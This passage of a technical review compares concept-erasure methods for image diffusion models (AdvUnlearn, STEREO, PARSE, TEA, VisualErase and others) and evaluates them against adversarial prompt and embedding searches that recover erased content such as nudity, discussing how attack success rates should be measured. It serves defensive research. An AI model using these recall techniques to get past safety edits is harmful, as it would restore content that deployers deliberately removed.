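Many newer image generators, such as Flux, use a diffusion transformer instead of a U-Net. A diffusion transformer passes the picture through a long series of similar blocks, normally at the same resolution, so it has no such bottleneck. Someone erasing a concept from one of these models has to choose which blocks to edit, and whether to edit the transformer or the text encoder.

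Some findings from U-Nets may carry over to transformers. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* describes research on U-Nets in which cross-attention brings in the prompt's content while self-attention deals more with spatial layout, and notes that researchers have seen similar patterns of localisation in transformers. But single-stream transformers pass text and image tokens through the same layers, so they have no separate cross-attention layers for a method like UCE to edit. Deng and colleagues cite Z-Erase, a concept erasure method designed for such models.

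Editing the text encoder avoids this problem. Lee and colleagues report that an encoder edited with HiRM also works in Flux without further training. However, Flux has a second text encoder, T5, and editing the CLIP encoder does not change it. A tester would need to check whether information about the erased concept can still reach the picture through T5.

The controlled experiment would be simpler on a transformer than on a U-Net. Blocks of the same type in a transformer are the same size, so training one block at a time would keep the number of editable weights equal. If image quality was also similar, any difference in recall between early, middle and late blocks would be easier to attribute to depth.

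## Methods designed to resist recall, as tested by their authors

Wu and Harandi did not design Scissorhands to resist recall attacks, and much of its resistance may come from damage to the model. Other researchers have since tried to build erasure methods that resist recall without ruining the model's pictures of other things. Most of these methods look for inputs that bring the concept back, then change the model so that those inputs stop working. Others change what the text encoder outputs, or how the U-Net handles pictures of the concept.

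### AdvUnlearn: searching and erasing in turn

Zhang and colleagues adapted adversarial training, which makes an image classifier more reliable by training it on inputs altered to fool it. AdvUnlearn puts one optimisation problem inside another:

minimise ℓ_u(θ, c*) over θ,

where c* minimises ℓ_atk(θ, c′) over inputs c′ close to c

Here θ stands for the weights being trained and c is an ordinary prompt for the concept. The inner problem is to find the input that best recalls the concept from the current model. Its loss, ℓ_atk, has the same form as RECORD's.

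The outer problem erases the concept for that input and penalises changes to other pictures:

ℓ_u(θ, c*) = ℓ_ESD(θ, c*) + γ E ‖ε̂(zₜ, r) − ε̂₀(zₜ, r)‖²

The first term is ESD's loss. In the second, r is a prompt from the retain set, and γ sets how strongly training protects other pictures. The retain set has 243 simple prompts, each for a photo of an object. A language model filtered out prompts that might evoke the erased concept.

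Training repeats the search and the update 1,000 times and changes only the text encoder. At 78.57 seconds per repetition, this takes about 22 hours on one graphics card. A faster version makes one search step per repetition instead of 30 and takes about three and a half hours, but the attack success rate for nudity rises from 21.13% to 28.87%.

Other design choices matter even more. These are the results for nudity under UnlearnDiffAtk:

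| Version of AdvUnlearn | ASR (%) | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default: search adds a prefix to the concept's name; filtered COCO objects as retain set | 21.13 | 19.34 | 0.290 |
| Search replaces the concept's name | 36.63 | 19.39 | 0.298 |
| Search shifts the vectors of the concept's name | 45.07 | 19.60 | 0.299 |
| Unfiltered COCO objects | 38.03 | 18.85 | 0.293 |
| Filtered ImageNet objects | 45.07 | 19.10 | 0.299 |
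| Unfiltered ImageNet objects | 51.41 | 19.09 | 0.301 |

All the alternatives have a higher CLIP score than the default, so the default follows prompts less well in exchange for some of its resistance. Similarly, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.7 improves the CLIP score from 0.282 to 0.300 but raises the ASR from 13.18% to 36.63%. Zhang and colleagues apparently tested these versions with the same attack they used for their main results. If so, AdvUnlearn may do worse against attacks that were not used in designing it.

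AdvUnlearn's best result is for Van Gogh's style. UnlearnDiffAtk recalled the style from the AdvUnlearn model with one of 50 prompts (2%), compared with 36% for ESD and between 52% and 96% for Forget-Me-Not, Concept Ablation, SPM and UCE. The AdvUnlearn model's FID was 16.96, almost the same as the unedited model's 16.70.

Users can also put the edited text encoder into related image generators. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the edited encoder reduced the ASR for nudity from 95.74% to 16.20%. The reduction was smaller in two other models that use the same kind of encoder, from 83.10% to 42.96% in Protogen and from 90.14% to 61.27% in DreamShaper.

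### STEREO, RECE and PARSE: erasing what the search finds

AdvUnlearn trains against one recalling input at a time, so a later update could undo the effect of an earlier one. STEREO, from 2025, collects the inputs before the final erasure. Its first stage alternates between searching for a recalling input and erasing the concept again, so each search has to find a new way around the erasure. Its second stage fine-tunes the model once against the strong inputs from the first stage.

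*Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues, 2026) describes SUMA as using a similar search but a gentler second stage. The embedding that the search learns for the concept starts out generic and becomes more specific. SUMA maps the finished embedding back to an earlier, more generic one that is close to it, so the weights need to change less. However, in the paper's test on nudity, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 83% of the time against SUMA and 8% against STEREO.

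RECE calculates its edits directly, as UCE does, instead of training the model, but it repeats the process. After each edit, it calculates the vector that would bring the concept back, then makes another edit to erase that vector. In the earlier UCE example, the matrix (3, 1) became (1, 1), and the vector (3, 0) still produced the old output for "church". A second edit that gives (3, 0) the output for "house" changes the matrix to (⅓, 1). The vector that brings back "church" is then (9, 0), and after a third edit it is (27, 0).

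In this example, a vector that recalls the erased concept always exists, but it soon becomes too large for an ordinary prompt to produce. Each edit also moves the output for the original word "church" further from the output for "house", so repeated edits can do more harm than the first.

PARSE combines direct calculation with a search. Saha, Anguluri and Gaur (2026), in *To Erase, or Not to Erase*, edit the value vectors that carry the prompt's content through cross-attention. They collect directions associated with the erased concept, subtract whatever those directions share with concepts to be kept, and remove what is left:

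P = I − E Eᵀ

The columns of E are the remaining directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others. Suppose "garbage truck" has the value vector (0.6, 0.8) and "tow truck" has (1, 0). Subtracting the shared part leaves the direction (0, 1). The projection P then changes the vector for "garbage truck" to (0.6, 0) but leaves the one for "tow truck" unchanged.

PARSE finds the concepts to erase by comparing how every token in the vocabulary steers the U-Net. It puts almost all the other tokens into the retain set, which averages about 40,000 items. The value vectors have at most 1,280 dimensions, so protecting every direction these tokens use would probably leave nothing to erase. PARSE presumably protects only the most important directions.

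PARSE then searches for a learned vector that still recalls the concept and adds the vector's direction to E if enough of it lies outside the protected directions. CCE, which learns a vector for an invented word, recalled nudity 24.00% of the time without this search and 3.41% with it. PARSE takes 10.7 minutes per concept on an H100 processor, after a one-off comparison of the vocabulary that takes about 4.9 hours on eight H100s.

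### HiRM and TEA: changing the text encoder's output

HiRM and TEA leave the U-Net unchanged and do not train against recalling inputs. Lee and colleagues designed HiRM to move the text encoder's final output for the concept towards a chosen target:

L = (1/T) Σₜ ‖hₜ − k rₜ‖²

Here T is the number of tokens, hₜ is the encoder's final output for token t, rₜ is the target and k sets the target's strength. The HiRM-R version uses random targets, while HiRM-S uses the output for a broader concept, such as "painting" for Van Gogh. Nudity has no obvious replacement, so HiRM-S subtracts the average difference between prompts with and without nudity.

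Lee and colleagues tested HiRM-S with two of Lu and colleagues' probes, averaging results over ten objects and three styles. The classifier found the erased concept in 9.4% of images when the original model began the picture, and in 7.0% when the sampler added extra noise. STEREO (3.2% and 1.1%) and gradient ascent (1.1% and 2.7%) resisted both probes better. But HiRM-S did much less harm to unrelated concepts, which the classifier recognised 81.1% of the time, compared with about 52% for each of the other two methods.

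HiRM edits the text encoder and leaves the U-Net unchanged, so the U-Net still has the concepts. HiRM's low figures show only that the U-Net seldom restores a concept when the text encoder steers it elsewhere. These probes can therefore overstate how much a text-encoder edit destroys.

*TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a second network, a discriminator, to check whether the edit has worked. The method pairs prompts that mention the concept with similar prompts that don't, called anchors. The discriminator is trained to distinguish the encoder's outputs for the two groups, while the encoder is trained to make this harder. Another loss term keeps the outputs for the anchors close to their original values.

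Farashah and colleagues justify this with a bound:

R_c ≤ R_a + ½ d

R_c is the chance that a prompt about the concept produces it, and R_a is the same chance for an anchor. The distance d is twice the largest difference between the share of concept prompts and the share of anchors that any classifier of a given kind flags. If the best such classifier flags 60% of the concept prompts and 50% of the anchors, d is 0.2. If the anchors then produce nudity 1% of the time, the concept prompts can produce it at most 11% of the time.

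The bound covers only prompts from the distribution that the concept prompts represent, and an attacker can search for rare prompts outside that distribution. The bound also assumes that all input passes through the edited encoder, so TEA, like AdvUnlearn, offers no protection against someone who feeds an embedding directly to the U-Net.

TEA trains in about five seconds on 250 pairs of prompts. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, Farashah and colleagues tested it with three existing sets of hostile prompts for nudity and got an average ASR of 1.14%. DES, which also edits the text encoder, scored 1.18%, and AdvUnlearn scored 1.38%. These differences are negligible, but TEA's CLIP score was somewhat better, at 30.72 compared with 30.48 for DES and 29.17 for AdvUnlearn. Farashah and colleagues leave open whether the erasure survives further training.

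### VisualErase: training on pairs of pictures

*VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that a model can still draw a concept after the usual prompts for it stop working. The method pairs each picture of the concept with an edited copy that lacks it. For nudity, the edit adds clothes, and for Van Gogh, it turns the painting into a realistic image. The U-Net then learns to turn a noisy version of the original into the edited copy.

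The noisy latent is zₜ = αz₁ + σε, where z₁ is the latent of the original picture, ε is random noise, and α and σ are known numbers. To reach the latent z₂ of the edited copy instead, the U-Net should estimate the noise as

ε* = (zₜ − αz₂)/σ

Suppose z₁ is 1 in one cell, z₂ is 0.5, α is 0.8, σ is 0.6 and the real noise is 0.5. The noisy latent is then 1.1, and the new target is (1.1 − 0.4)/0.6, or about 1.17. Denoising with this larger noise estimate gives 0.5 rather than 1.

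VisualErase trains the U-Net towards this target with both the picture's prompt and an empty one. The empty prompt was essential for resisting TINA+, a test that uses inversion without text. TINA+ recalled Van Gogh's style 66% of the time when training used only the picture's prompt, 2% when it used only the empty prompt, and 0% when it used both.

Training on both halves worsened the FID to 22.0. Adding a loss term that keeps the U-Net's response to the edited copies unchanged lowered it to 14.7, compared with 14.0 for the unedited model. Training took 14.2 minutes on an H100, about half as long as STEREO.

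### Which methods now lead on Stable Diffusion 1.4

Several methods have almost eliminated recall by the older prompt searches. Xiang and colleagues tested recall of Van Gogh's style and found that UnlearnDiffAtk never succeeded against STEREO or VisualErase. They used 50 cases, so the true success rate could still be as high as about 7%. Saha and colleagues also found no successes for Van Gogh's style when they tested UnlearnDiffAtk against STEREO and PARSE.

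The methods differ more clearly when attacked with learned vectors and inversion. The table gives ASRs in percent. Saha and colleagues ran the tests in which PARSE performs best, and Xiang and colleagues ran those in which VisualErase performs best.

| Test and concept | Best method | STEREO | AdvUnlearn | FID of best method / unedited model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCE, nudity | PARSE: 3.4 | 5.4 | 67.7 | 14.24 / 14.23 |
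| CCE, Van Gogh | PARSE: 6.0 | 16.9 | 54.9 | 14.30 / 14.23 |
| CCE, garbage truck | PARSE: 8.6 | 9.8 | 91.3 | 14.42 / 14.23 |
| CCE, Van Gogh | VisualErase: 0.0 | 4.0 | 44.0 | 14.7 / 14.0 |
| TINA+, Van Gogh | VisualErase: 0.0 | 46.0 | 68.0 | 14.7 / 14.0 |
| TINA+, nudity | VisualErase: 0.0 | 47.5 | 44.9 | 15.5 / 14.0 |

PARSE and VisualErase therefore lead these comparisons, with little loss of image quality, as measured by FID. Neither study tested both, so it is unclear which is better overall. PARSE edits only the value side of cross-attention, which could make it vulnerable to inversion. When Xiang and colleagues limited their own training to the keys and values in cross-attention, TINA+ recalled Van Gogh's style 46% of the time.

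VisualErase's lead under TINA+ calls for some caution, partly because some of the same people developed both. As with other inversion tests, recall doesn't prove that the weights kept the concept. For nudity, TINA+ succeeded 42.4% of the time on the unedited model, slightly less often than on the model edited with STEREO. The test therefore shows that VisualErase behaves differently from the other methods, but gives little evidence of how much they removed.

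STEREO resists learned vectors well, but it lowers image quality more. Its FID was between 1.7 and 2.5 points above the unedited model's for nudity and Van Gogh in these two studies. Chatthee and colleagues found a much larger change after erasing nudity when they used CMMD, which here measures how much a model's pictures differ from the unedited model's (lower is better). STEREO scored 139.47, compared with 13.94 for ESD and 4.05 for UCE. A model can draw realistic pictures that differ greatly from the original model's, which may be why FID shows less damage.

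In contrast, Chatthee and colleagues' method preserves image quality better but resists recall less well. It pushes the concept's representation away from its old position only up to a set limit, while holding it near a broader concept. Its CMMD was only 1.43, but UnlearnDiffAtk recalled nudity 83% of the time. DUO, which trains the model to prefer safe pictures to unsafe ones, fell in between, with a CMMD of 6.44 and an attack success rate of 47%.

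### Scissorhands in the newer comparisons

Scissorhands is missing from most of this work. Xiang and colleagues cite it but do not test it. Saha and colleagues, Farashah and colleagues, and Chatthee and colleagues leave it out of their main comparisons. Only Zhang and colleagues and Lee and colleagues report results for it, so it is unknown how Scissorhands compares with STEREO, PARSE, TEA or VisualErase under the same attack.

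Lee and colleagues trained a new model that still follows its prompts, so their results for nudity help explain why Scissorhands resists recall. Zhang and colleagues (2024) and Lee and colleagues (2026) both used UnlearnDiffAtk.

| Method | ASR / CLIP score in 2024 | ASR / CLIP score in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 100 / 0.311 | 78.17 / 0.315 |
| ESD | 73.24 / 0.302 | 74.65 / 0.313 |
| SalUn | 11.27 / 0.287 | 9.80 / 0.293 |
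| EraseDiff | 2.11 / 0.180 | 18.31 / 0.307 |
| Scissorhands | 7.04 / 0.235 | 23.24 / 0.309 |

The two studies' results are nearly the same for ESD and SalUn but differ for EraseDiff and Scissorhands, whose models in the 2024 study had largely stopped following prompts. Recall succeeded on 33 of 142 prompts with the less damaged Scissorhands model, compared with about 10 with the more damaged one. This is good evidence that damage accounted for much of the earlier resistance to recalling nudity, although other differences in training may have contributed.

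With a working model, Scissorhands no longer stands out. Its ASR of 23.24% is close to those of RECE (21.83%), HiRM-R (22.54%) and HiRM-S (19.01%). With 142 prompts, these differences could easily be due to chance. On one set of Ring-A-Bell prompts, the ASR was 11.58% for Scissorhands and 1.05% for HiRM-S.

Lee and colleagues also list results from UnlearnCanvas, which include styles. HiRM-S did better than Scissorhands on all four measures. The test used plain prompts, with no search for inputs that might bring back the erased concept. A classifier no longer recognised the erased style in 95.84% of Scissorhands' pictures and 96.20% of HiRM-S's. For erased objects, the figures were 80.73% and 96.20%. The classifier still recognised other styles in 80.42% of Scissorhands' pictures and 92.67% of HiRM-S's, and other objects in 81.15% and 97.77%.

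### Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux

TEA also works on Stable Diffusion 3.5, which uses a transformer instead of a U-Net and includes the T5 text encoder. The table gives Farashah and colleagues' results for nudity, averaged over the same three sets of hostile prompts. The SAFREE method adjusts the prompt's embedding during generation.

| Method | ASR (%) | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 42.79 | – | 32.25 |
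| SAFREE | 25.10 | 9.80 | 31.88 |
| DES | 24.86 | 8.87 | 32.12 |
| TEA | 7.49 | 11.03 | 31.13 |

TEA resisted recall best but did the most harm to other pictures. It was also less effective on Stable Diffusion 3.5, where it reduced the ASR to about one sixth of the unedited model's, than on version 1.4, where it reduced it to about one eightieth. The prompts come from existing sets, and the unedited version 3.5 is already less vulnerable to them, so a prompt search aimed at this model could well recall more. Farashah and colleagues report that the edited encoders also lowered the ASR in Flux without further training.

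HiRM was less effective on Flux than methods trained for that model. On one set of Ring-A-Bell prompts, unedited Flux produced nudity 88.42% of the time. Replacing its CLIP encoder with HiRM-R's lowered the rate to 37.89%, compared with 29.47% for EraseAnything, a method developed for Flux, and 11.58% for Concept Ablation. One possible reason is that HiRM leaves Flux's T5 encoder unchanged.

Combining edits worked better. Adding HiRM-R's encoder to either Concept Ablation or EraseAnything reduced the figure to 3.16% without changing the CLIP score. Edits to the text encoder and the image generator seem to fail on different prompts, so fewer prompts succeed against both.

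Chatthee and colleagues also tested their method on Flux, but only with plain prompts. With their method, a classifier found the erased concept in 1% of pictures, compared with 33% for UCE and none for ESD. These figures don't show how well the method resists deliberate attempts to recall the concept.

### How much the choice of test matters

Researchers who propose a method usually choose the attacks, the classifier and the settings of its rivals. AdvUnlearn shows how much depends on the attack. Zhang and colleagues tested it in four ways, with these ASRs in percent:

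| Test | Nudity | Van Gogh | Church | Parachute | Tench | Garbage truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ (prompt search) | 3.52 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| PH2P (prompt search) | 5.63 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk (prompt search) | 21.13 | 2 | 6 | 14 | 4 | 8 |
| CCE (learned vector) | 39.44 | 28 | 36 | 48 | 24 | 44 |

CCE succeeded in 24% to 48% of cases, including 28% for Van Gogh's style, where UnlearnDiffAtk had succeeded in only 2%. Saha and colleagues' version of CCE recalled garbage trucks 91.32% of the time, about twice as often as in Zhang and colleagues' test. But their version of UnlearnDiffAtk recalled them only 2.03% of the time, compared with 8% in Zhang and colleagues' test, so neither study consistently found AdvUnlearn easier to attack.

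CCE passes its learned word through the text encoder, so AdvUnlearn's edit to the encoder can still weaken the word's effect. Beerens and colleagues' learned embeddings bypass the encoder, and they recalled Van Gogh's style up to 99.0% of the time. AdvUnlearn's ASR for Van Gogh therefore ranges from 0% to 99%, depending on the test.

Methods also tend to do best on tests that resemble their training. STEREO and PARSE search for learned vectors while erasing, and both resist CCE well. VisualErase trains with an empty prompt and leads under TINA+, which uses no text. This makes the results a poor guide to other attacks, though not wrong, since a defence should work against the attack its designers had in mind. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, for example, STEREO withstood six attacks aimed at recalling Taylor Swift's face, but the model produced the face 94% of the time under TINA+.

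HiRM is a partial exception. HiRM-S erases nudity using the same kind of direction that Ring-A-Bell uses to find its prompts, which could explain why it resists those prompts. But HiRM-R, which uses random directions, resisted them about as well.

Attacks with the same name can give very different results. UnlearnDiffAtk recalled nudity from ESD 92% of the time in a test by Chatthee and colleagues, 74.65% in one by Lee and colleagues, 44.21% in one by Saha and colleagues and 5.6% in one by Xiang and colleagues. Differences in the classifier used to detect nudity probably explain some of this variation. Xiang and colleagues replaced the usual one, NudeNet, because they found that it often flagged censored or harmless pictures.

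A stricter classifier should also lower the unedited model's ASR, and it did. But ESD's ASR was 14% of the unedited model's in Xiang and colleagues' test and 95% in Lee and colleagues', so the ESD models or the searches must also have differed.

Some results also look unreliable. In Xiang and colleagues' nudity tests, CCE succeeded 49.3% of the time against AdvUnlearn but only 3.5% of the time against the unedited model, which can readily draw nudity. CCE's learned vectors evidently worked badly on the unedited model, so a low CCE score for nudity in that study is weak evidence that a method removed the concept.

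Comparisons also depend on the settings used for the rival methods. After Lee and colleagues erased nudity with RECE, the model's CLIP score fell from 0.315 to 0.277. In Saha and colleagues' tests, RECE lowered the score only from 0.314 to 0.309 (reported as 31.36 and 30.91). Comparing a new method's image quality with RECE's would therefore lead to different conclusions depending on which of these two RECE models was used.

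None of the five comparisons from 2026 used RECORD, a prompt search that had recalled concepts from AdvUnlearn far more often than earlier searches. The near-zero recall rates for STEREO, PARSE, TEA and VisualErase come from those earlier searches and might be considerably higher under a stronger one.

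## How resistance to recall should be measured

An attack success rate (ASR) measures how often one test recalled a concept, which is a lower bound on how often someone could recall it. Beerens and colleagues call a model robust if it consistently fails to generate the erased content with any prompt and any seed, but a tester can try only a tiny fraction of these. For each input, some share of the generated pictures shows the concept. The ASR averages this share over the inputs the test found, so it can't exceed the share for the most effective input possible. The ASR can be too high only if the classifier detects the concept in pictures that don't show it, or if the input already contains part of the concept, as a half-finished picture of a church does.

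The bound can be very loose. On a model with churches erased by ESD, Beerens and colleagues got 4.8% with UnlearnDiffAtk, 20.2% with the plain prompt, 24.6% with P4D, 75.2% with RECORD and 100% with a learned embedding.

Rankings have the same problem, because if two models can both draw churches every time with the right input, a test ranks them by how often its search finds that input. The table shows the ASR for churches, in percent, from two studies that both used UnlearnDiffAtk.

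| Method | AdvUnlearn study (2024) | RECORD study (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| SPM | 94 | 22.8 |
| SalUn | 62 | 5.4 |
| ESD | 60 | 4.8 |
| EraseDiff | 52 | 2.6 |
| Scissorhands | 6 | 4.4 |
| AdvUnlearn | 6 | 1.4 |

In the first study, Scissorhands is far more resistant than EraseDiff. In the second, EraseDiff has the lower figure, but the gap is small (13 pictures against 22) and could be due to chance. Someone who read only the second study's UnlearnDiffAtk results would have no reason to think Scissorhands is unusually resistant.

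### Why ESD scored 60% in one study and 4.8% in another

Zhang and colleagues' AdvUnlearn study reports the 60% figure for ESD on churches. *To Generate or Not?* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023), which introduced UnlearnDiffAtk, reports the same figure and adds that 14% of the prompts worked before any search. Beerens and colleagues took most of their edited models from the AdvUnlearn study, so both ESD results probably describe the same weights, but the tests differed in almost everything else.

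| | 60% | 4.8% |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a success | A prompt that works with its own seed | A picture that shows a church |
| Successes | 30 of 50 prompts | 24 of 500 pictures |
| Seeds | One fixed seed for each prompt | Ten pictures for each prompt, with no seed fixed in advance |
| Starting text | 50 varied descriptions of churches | One prompt for a church, followed by random tokens |
| Tokens searched | 3, placed before the description | 64 |
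| Classifier | A network trained on ImageNet photographs | Stable Diffusion 2.1, choosing from 51 labels |
| Plain prompt | 14% | 20.2% |

The seed may matter most. A search with a fixed seed looks for a prompt that works from one pattern of noise, and that prompt may fail from any other. Beerens and colleagues report that prompts found this way "almost completely fail" with different seeds.

The counting rule also makes a large difference. If one success in ten pictures were enough for a prompt to count, the 4.8% would rise to between 6% and 48%. Even 48% is below 60%, so the counting rule can't explain the whole gap.

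Repeated attempts could explain the rest. If each attempt has a 4.8% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.048)ᵏ

This reaches 60% at k = 19, and the fixed-seed search may have had up to 40 attempts for each prompt. Successive prompts in a search resemble each other, so the attempts are not fully independent, but the two results could be compatible without any difference in the model.

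In a 2023 study, Zhang and colleagues erased nudity from a diffusion model with ESD, then tried to recall it by putting random tokens in front of each prompt. They allowed 40 attempts per prompt, the same number as for their optimised attack, UnlearnDiffAtk. The plain prompts succeeded 20.42% of the time, random tokens 57.75% and UnlearnDiffAtk 76.05%. More attempts without optimisation therefore achieved about two thirds of the increase over plain prompts.

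The length of the searched text probably contributed too. In the 2023 study, the ASR for nudity stayed between 71% and 76% with three to nine added tokens, and the paper warns that too many can hinder the search. Beerens and colleagues used 64, and their searched prompts did worse than the plain prompt they started from.

The classifier is a less likely cause. A stricter classifier would lower both scores, but the study with the lower ASR had the higher plain-prompt score. The plain prompts also differed, though, so this isn't conclusive.

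Nobody has changed these factors one at a time, so their separate contributions are unknown. A tester could separate several of them without a new search by taking the 50 prompts found with fixed seeds, generating ten pictures from each with new seeds, and running both classifiers on all the pictures. Comparing the original seeds with the new ones would show the effect of the seed, and counting the pictures both by prompt and individually would show the effect of the counting rule. Only the starting text and the number of tokens would need new searches.

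Even the same research group can get different results. For ESD, the group reported 54% in its 2023 study and 58% in its 2024 study for parachutes, 24% and 26% for garbage trucks, and 36% and 48% for tench. The difference for tench is six prompts out of 50.

A fixed-seed test suits a model that people can download, because they control the seed. A service that picks the seed itself is better tested with many seeds, because a prompt that works with most seeds is a greater concern there than one that works with a single seed.

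### Correcting for the classifier

A classifier misses some pictures of the concept and finds the concept in some pictures that lack it. If r is the true share of pictures with the concept, s is the share of these that the classifier recognises, and f is its false positive rate, the measured ASR is

a = s r + f (1 − r)

so that

r = (a − f) / (s − f)

Beerens and colleagues ran their classifier on pictures from the unedited model, which gives an estimate of s for each concept. The estimate is rough because the unedited model may sometimes fail to draw what the prompt requests. With f set to zero, the correction is a simple division. The table applies it to the highest ASRs for Scissorhands from any prompt, including the plain one, and to the highest from learned embeddings. The most successful prompts for nudity were RECORD's 16-token prompts, its shortest.

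| Concept | Unedited model (%) | Best prompt: ASR, then share of unedited (%) | Best embedding: ASR, then share of unedited (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 98.8 | 8.6 → 8.7 | 64.6 → 65.4 |
| Garbage truck | 93.4 | 9.2 → 9.9 | 18.0 → 19.3 |
| Parachute | 84.0 | 2.2 → 2.6 | 4.8 → 5.7 |
| Nudity | 87.6 | 23.6 → 26.9 | 87.6 → 100 |

The correction is negligible for churches but important for nudity. The edited model with an ASR of 87.6% did as well as the unedited one, so the failure of the other eighth of attempts is not evidence that the erasure still works.

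Edited models can exceed the unedited model's score, so that score isn't an upper limit. Embeddings recalled nudity from SalUn in 99.8% of pictures and parachutes from ESD in 99.4%, which are 114% and 118% of the unedited model's scores. An embedding learned from many pictures of a concept may produce more typical examples than a plain prompt does. A better reference would be the same search run on the unedited model. If that search also reached 99.8% for nudity, Scissorhands' 87.6% would be 88% of the reference instead of 100%.

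False positives matter most when the ASR is low. If the classifier wrongly detected a parachute in 2% of pictures without one, Scissorhands' 2.2% ASR for parachutes would correspond to a true rate of only about 0.2%. Testers can estimate the false positive rate by running the classifier on pictures of unrelated things. These pictures should come from the edited model, because broken pictures may cause classification errors that normal ones don't.

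Most studies detect nudity with NudeNet, which Xiang and colleagues found often flags censored or harmless pictures. Neither the 2023 study by Zhang and colleagues nor the later AdvUnlearn study gives NudeNet's false positive rate. This rate matters especially when a search stops as soon as the classifier flags a picture. If each picture has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the program checks 40 pictures, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33%. The real figure would be lower because a classifier tends to treat similar pictures alike, but an attack success rate of 10% or 20% from such a test could still include many mistakes. A second classifier should confirm the successes, and people should check a sample of the pictures.

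The threshold for success can matter as much as the classifier's accuracy. In the 2023 study, UnlearnDiffAtk recalled Van Gogh's style from ESD 32% of the time when Van Gogh had to be the classifier's first choice among 129 styles, and 76% of the time when he only had to be in its top three. The number of options also varies between studies. Beerens and colleagues' classifier chose from 50 painters, while the one Chatthee and colleagues used chose from 1,119 artists. With the longest list, the classifier has far more chances to attribute a picture that looks roughly like a Van Gogh to a similar painter.

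### How many pictures a test really contains

The 500 pictures in each of Beerens and colleagues' prompt tests aren't 500 independent results, because they come from only 50 prompts and a prompt that works once is more likely to work again. With m pictures per prompt and a correlation ρ between pictures from the same prompt, n pictures carry about as much information as

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) ρ)

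independent ones. The study doesn't report ρ. With an assumed value of 0.5, the formula gives 500 / 5.5, or about 91.

For an ASR of p, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n_eff), where n_eff is the effective number of independent pictures. Scissorhands' 8.6% ASR for churches would have a margin of 2.5 percentage points with 500 independent pictures, but about 6 points with 91.

This doesn't undermine the result for churches. Beerens and colleagues also attacked RECE, the closest competitor, and RECORD recalled churches from it in 46.4% of pictures. Scissorhands' lead on parachutes is less secure. RECORD recalled them in 2.0% of pictures from Scissorhands and 10.0% from RECE, a difference of 8 percentage points with a margin of error of nearly 7.

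Generating 100 pictures per prompt instead of ten would raise n_eff only from 91 to 99. Using 100 prompts with five pictures each would raise it to 167 while keeping the total at 500 pictures, but it would double the number of searches, which take most of the computing time. RECORD takes 1,859 seconds to run with 64 tokens. If each run produces one prompt, as seems likely, 50 prompts take about 26 hours on one graphics card for each model and concept. Publishing the number of successes for every prompt would require no extra computation and would let readers estimate ρ themselves.

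A claim about how well an unlearning method resists recall requires tests on several models from separate training runs, because results can vary between runs. A margin of 6 points measured on one edited model applies only to that model. Another run of Scissorhands with the same settings could produce a model that is easier or harder to recall from.

### Success before the search and time to succeed

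A simple addition is to report how many prompts produced the erased concept before the search began. Chatthee and colleagues do this for nudity and also give the average time UnlearnDiffAtk took per prompt. The last column below is that time divided by the share of prompts that did not already work.

| Method | Success before search (%) | Success after search (%) | Average time (minutes) | Time per prompt that needed a search (minutes) |
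|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACE | 55 | 92 | 7.11 | 15.8 |
| UCE | 41 | 92 | 8.35 | 14.2 |
| ESD | 26 | 92 | 9.89 | 13.4 |
| Concept Ablation | 20 | 88 | 9.98 | 12.5 |
| SUMA | 16 | 83 | 11.80 | 14.0 |
| Chatthee and colleagues' method | 8 | 83 | 11.46 | 12.5 |
| DUO | 2 | 47 | 13.45 | 13.7 |
| STEREO | 0 | 8 | 14.74 | 14.7 |

MACE, UCE and ESD all ended at 92%, although MACE failed on ordinary prompts about twice as often as ESD. The failure rate on ordinary prompts is useful for judging everyday use, but it doesn't measure resistance to recall, since DUO and STEREO both started near zero and ended 39 points apart.

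The last column gives reason to doubt Chatthee and colleagues' reading of a longer average time as a sign of greater resistance. If prompts that already work take almost no time, the remaining ones took between 12.5 and 15.8 minutes for every method, and they took longer for MACE than for STEREO, even though erased concepts are far easier to recall from MACE. Most of the variation in average time would then come from how many prompts needed no search.

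The number of minutes a search takes also depends on the hardware and the program. For UnlearnDiffAtk, the 2023 study reports averages of 26 to 39 minutes per prompt on one kind of graphics card, while Beerens and colleagues report about 17 minutes on a faster one, even with a much longer prompt. A more useful measure would be the share of prompts recalled after 1, 5, 10, 20 and 40 search steps. If that share is still rising at the last step, a longer search would probably recall more.

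### Scores based on unfinished pictures

Sen Sharma, Sarkar and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Concealment?*, propose two scores that don't depend on finding a prompt. The original model runs the first fraction ψ of the sampling steps and the edited model completes the picture, as in Lu and colleagues' completion probe. The paper varies ψ from 0.001 to 0.55.

For the Concept Confidence Score, a classifier learns to distinguish the original model's pictures for a prompt from the edited model's. It then estimates the probability that each completed picture belongs with the original ones. The Concept Retrieval Score compares features of the pictures instead. Its version for erased concepts is the average of

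(2/π) arctan(cos(f(p), f(u)))

where f(p) and f(u) are the features of a completed picture and of one from the edited model alone, and cos is their cosine similarity.

Both scores vary continuously, so they can show a partial return that a yes-or-no classifier would miss. With ESD, for example, Van Gogh's style returned at ψ = 0.25 and nudity at ψ = 0.089.

However, the published definitions don't match how Sen Sharma and colleagues interpret the scores. For concepts that the model should keep, the Concept Retrieval Score is 1 minus the same expression, with the original model's pictures in place of the edited model's. Since arctan(1) is π/4, identical pictures score 0.5 and unrelated ones score 1. But they treat a high score as good preservation and report values up to 0.99, which by the formula would mean almost no resemblance. Similarly, the formula for the Concept Confidence Score gives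 a low score to a picture in which an erased concept returns, yet the results table marks low scores as better.

The choice of classifier can also change the result substantially. For the prompt "Bedroom" on a model with Van Gogh's style erased, three classifiers gave confidence scores of 0.41, 0.45 and 0.99.

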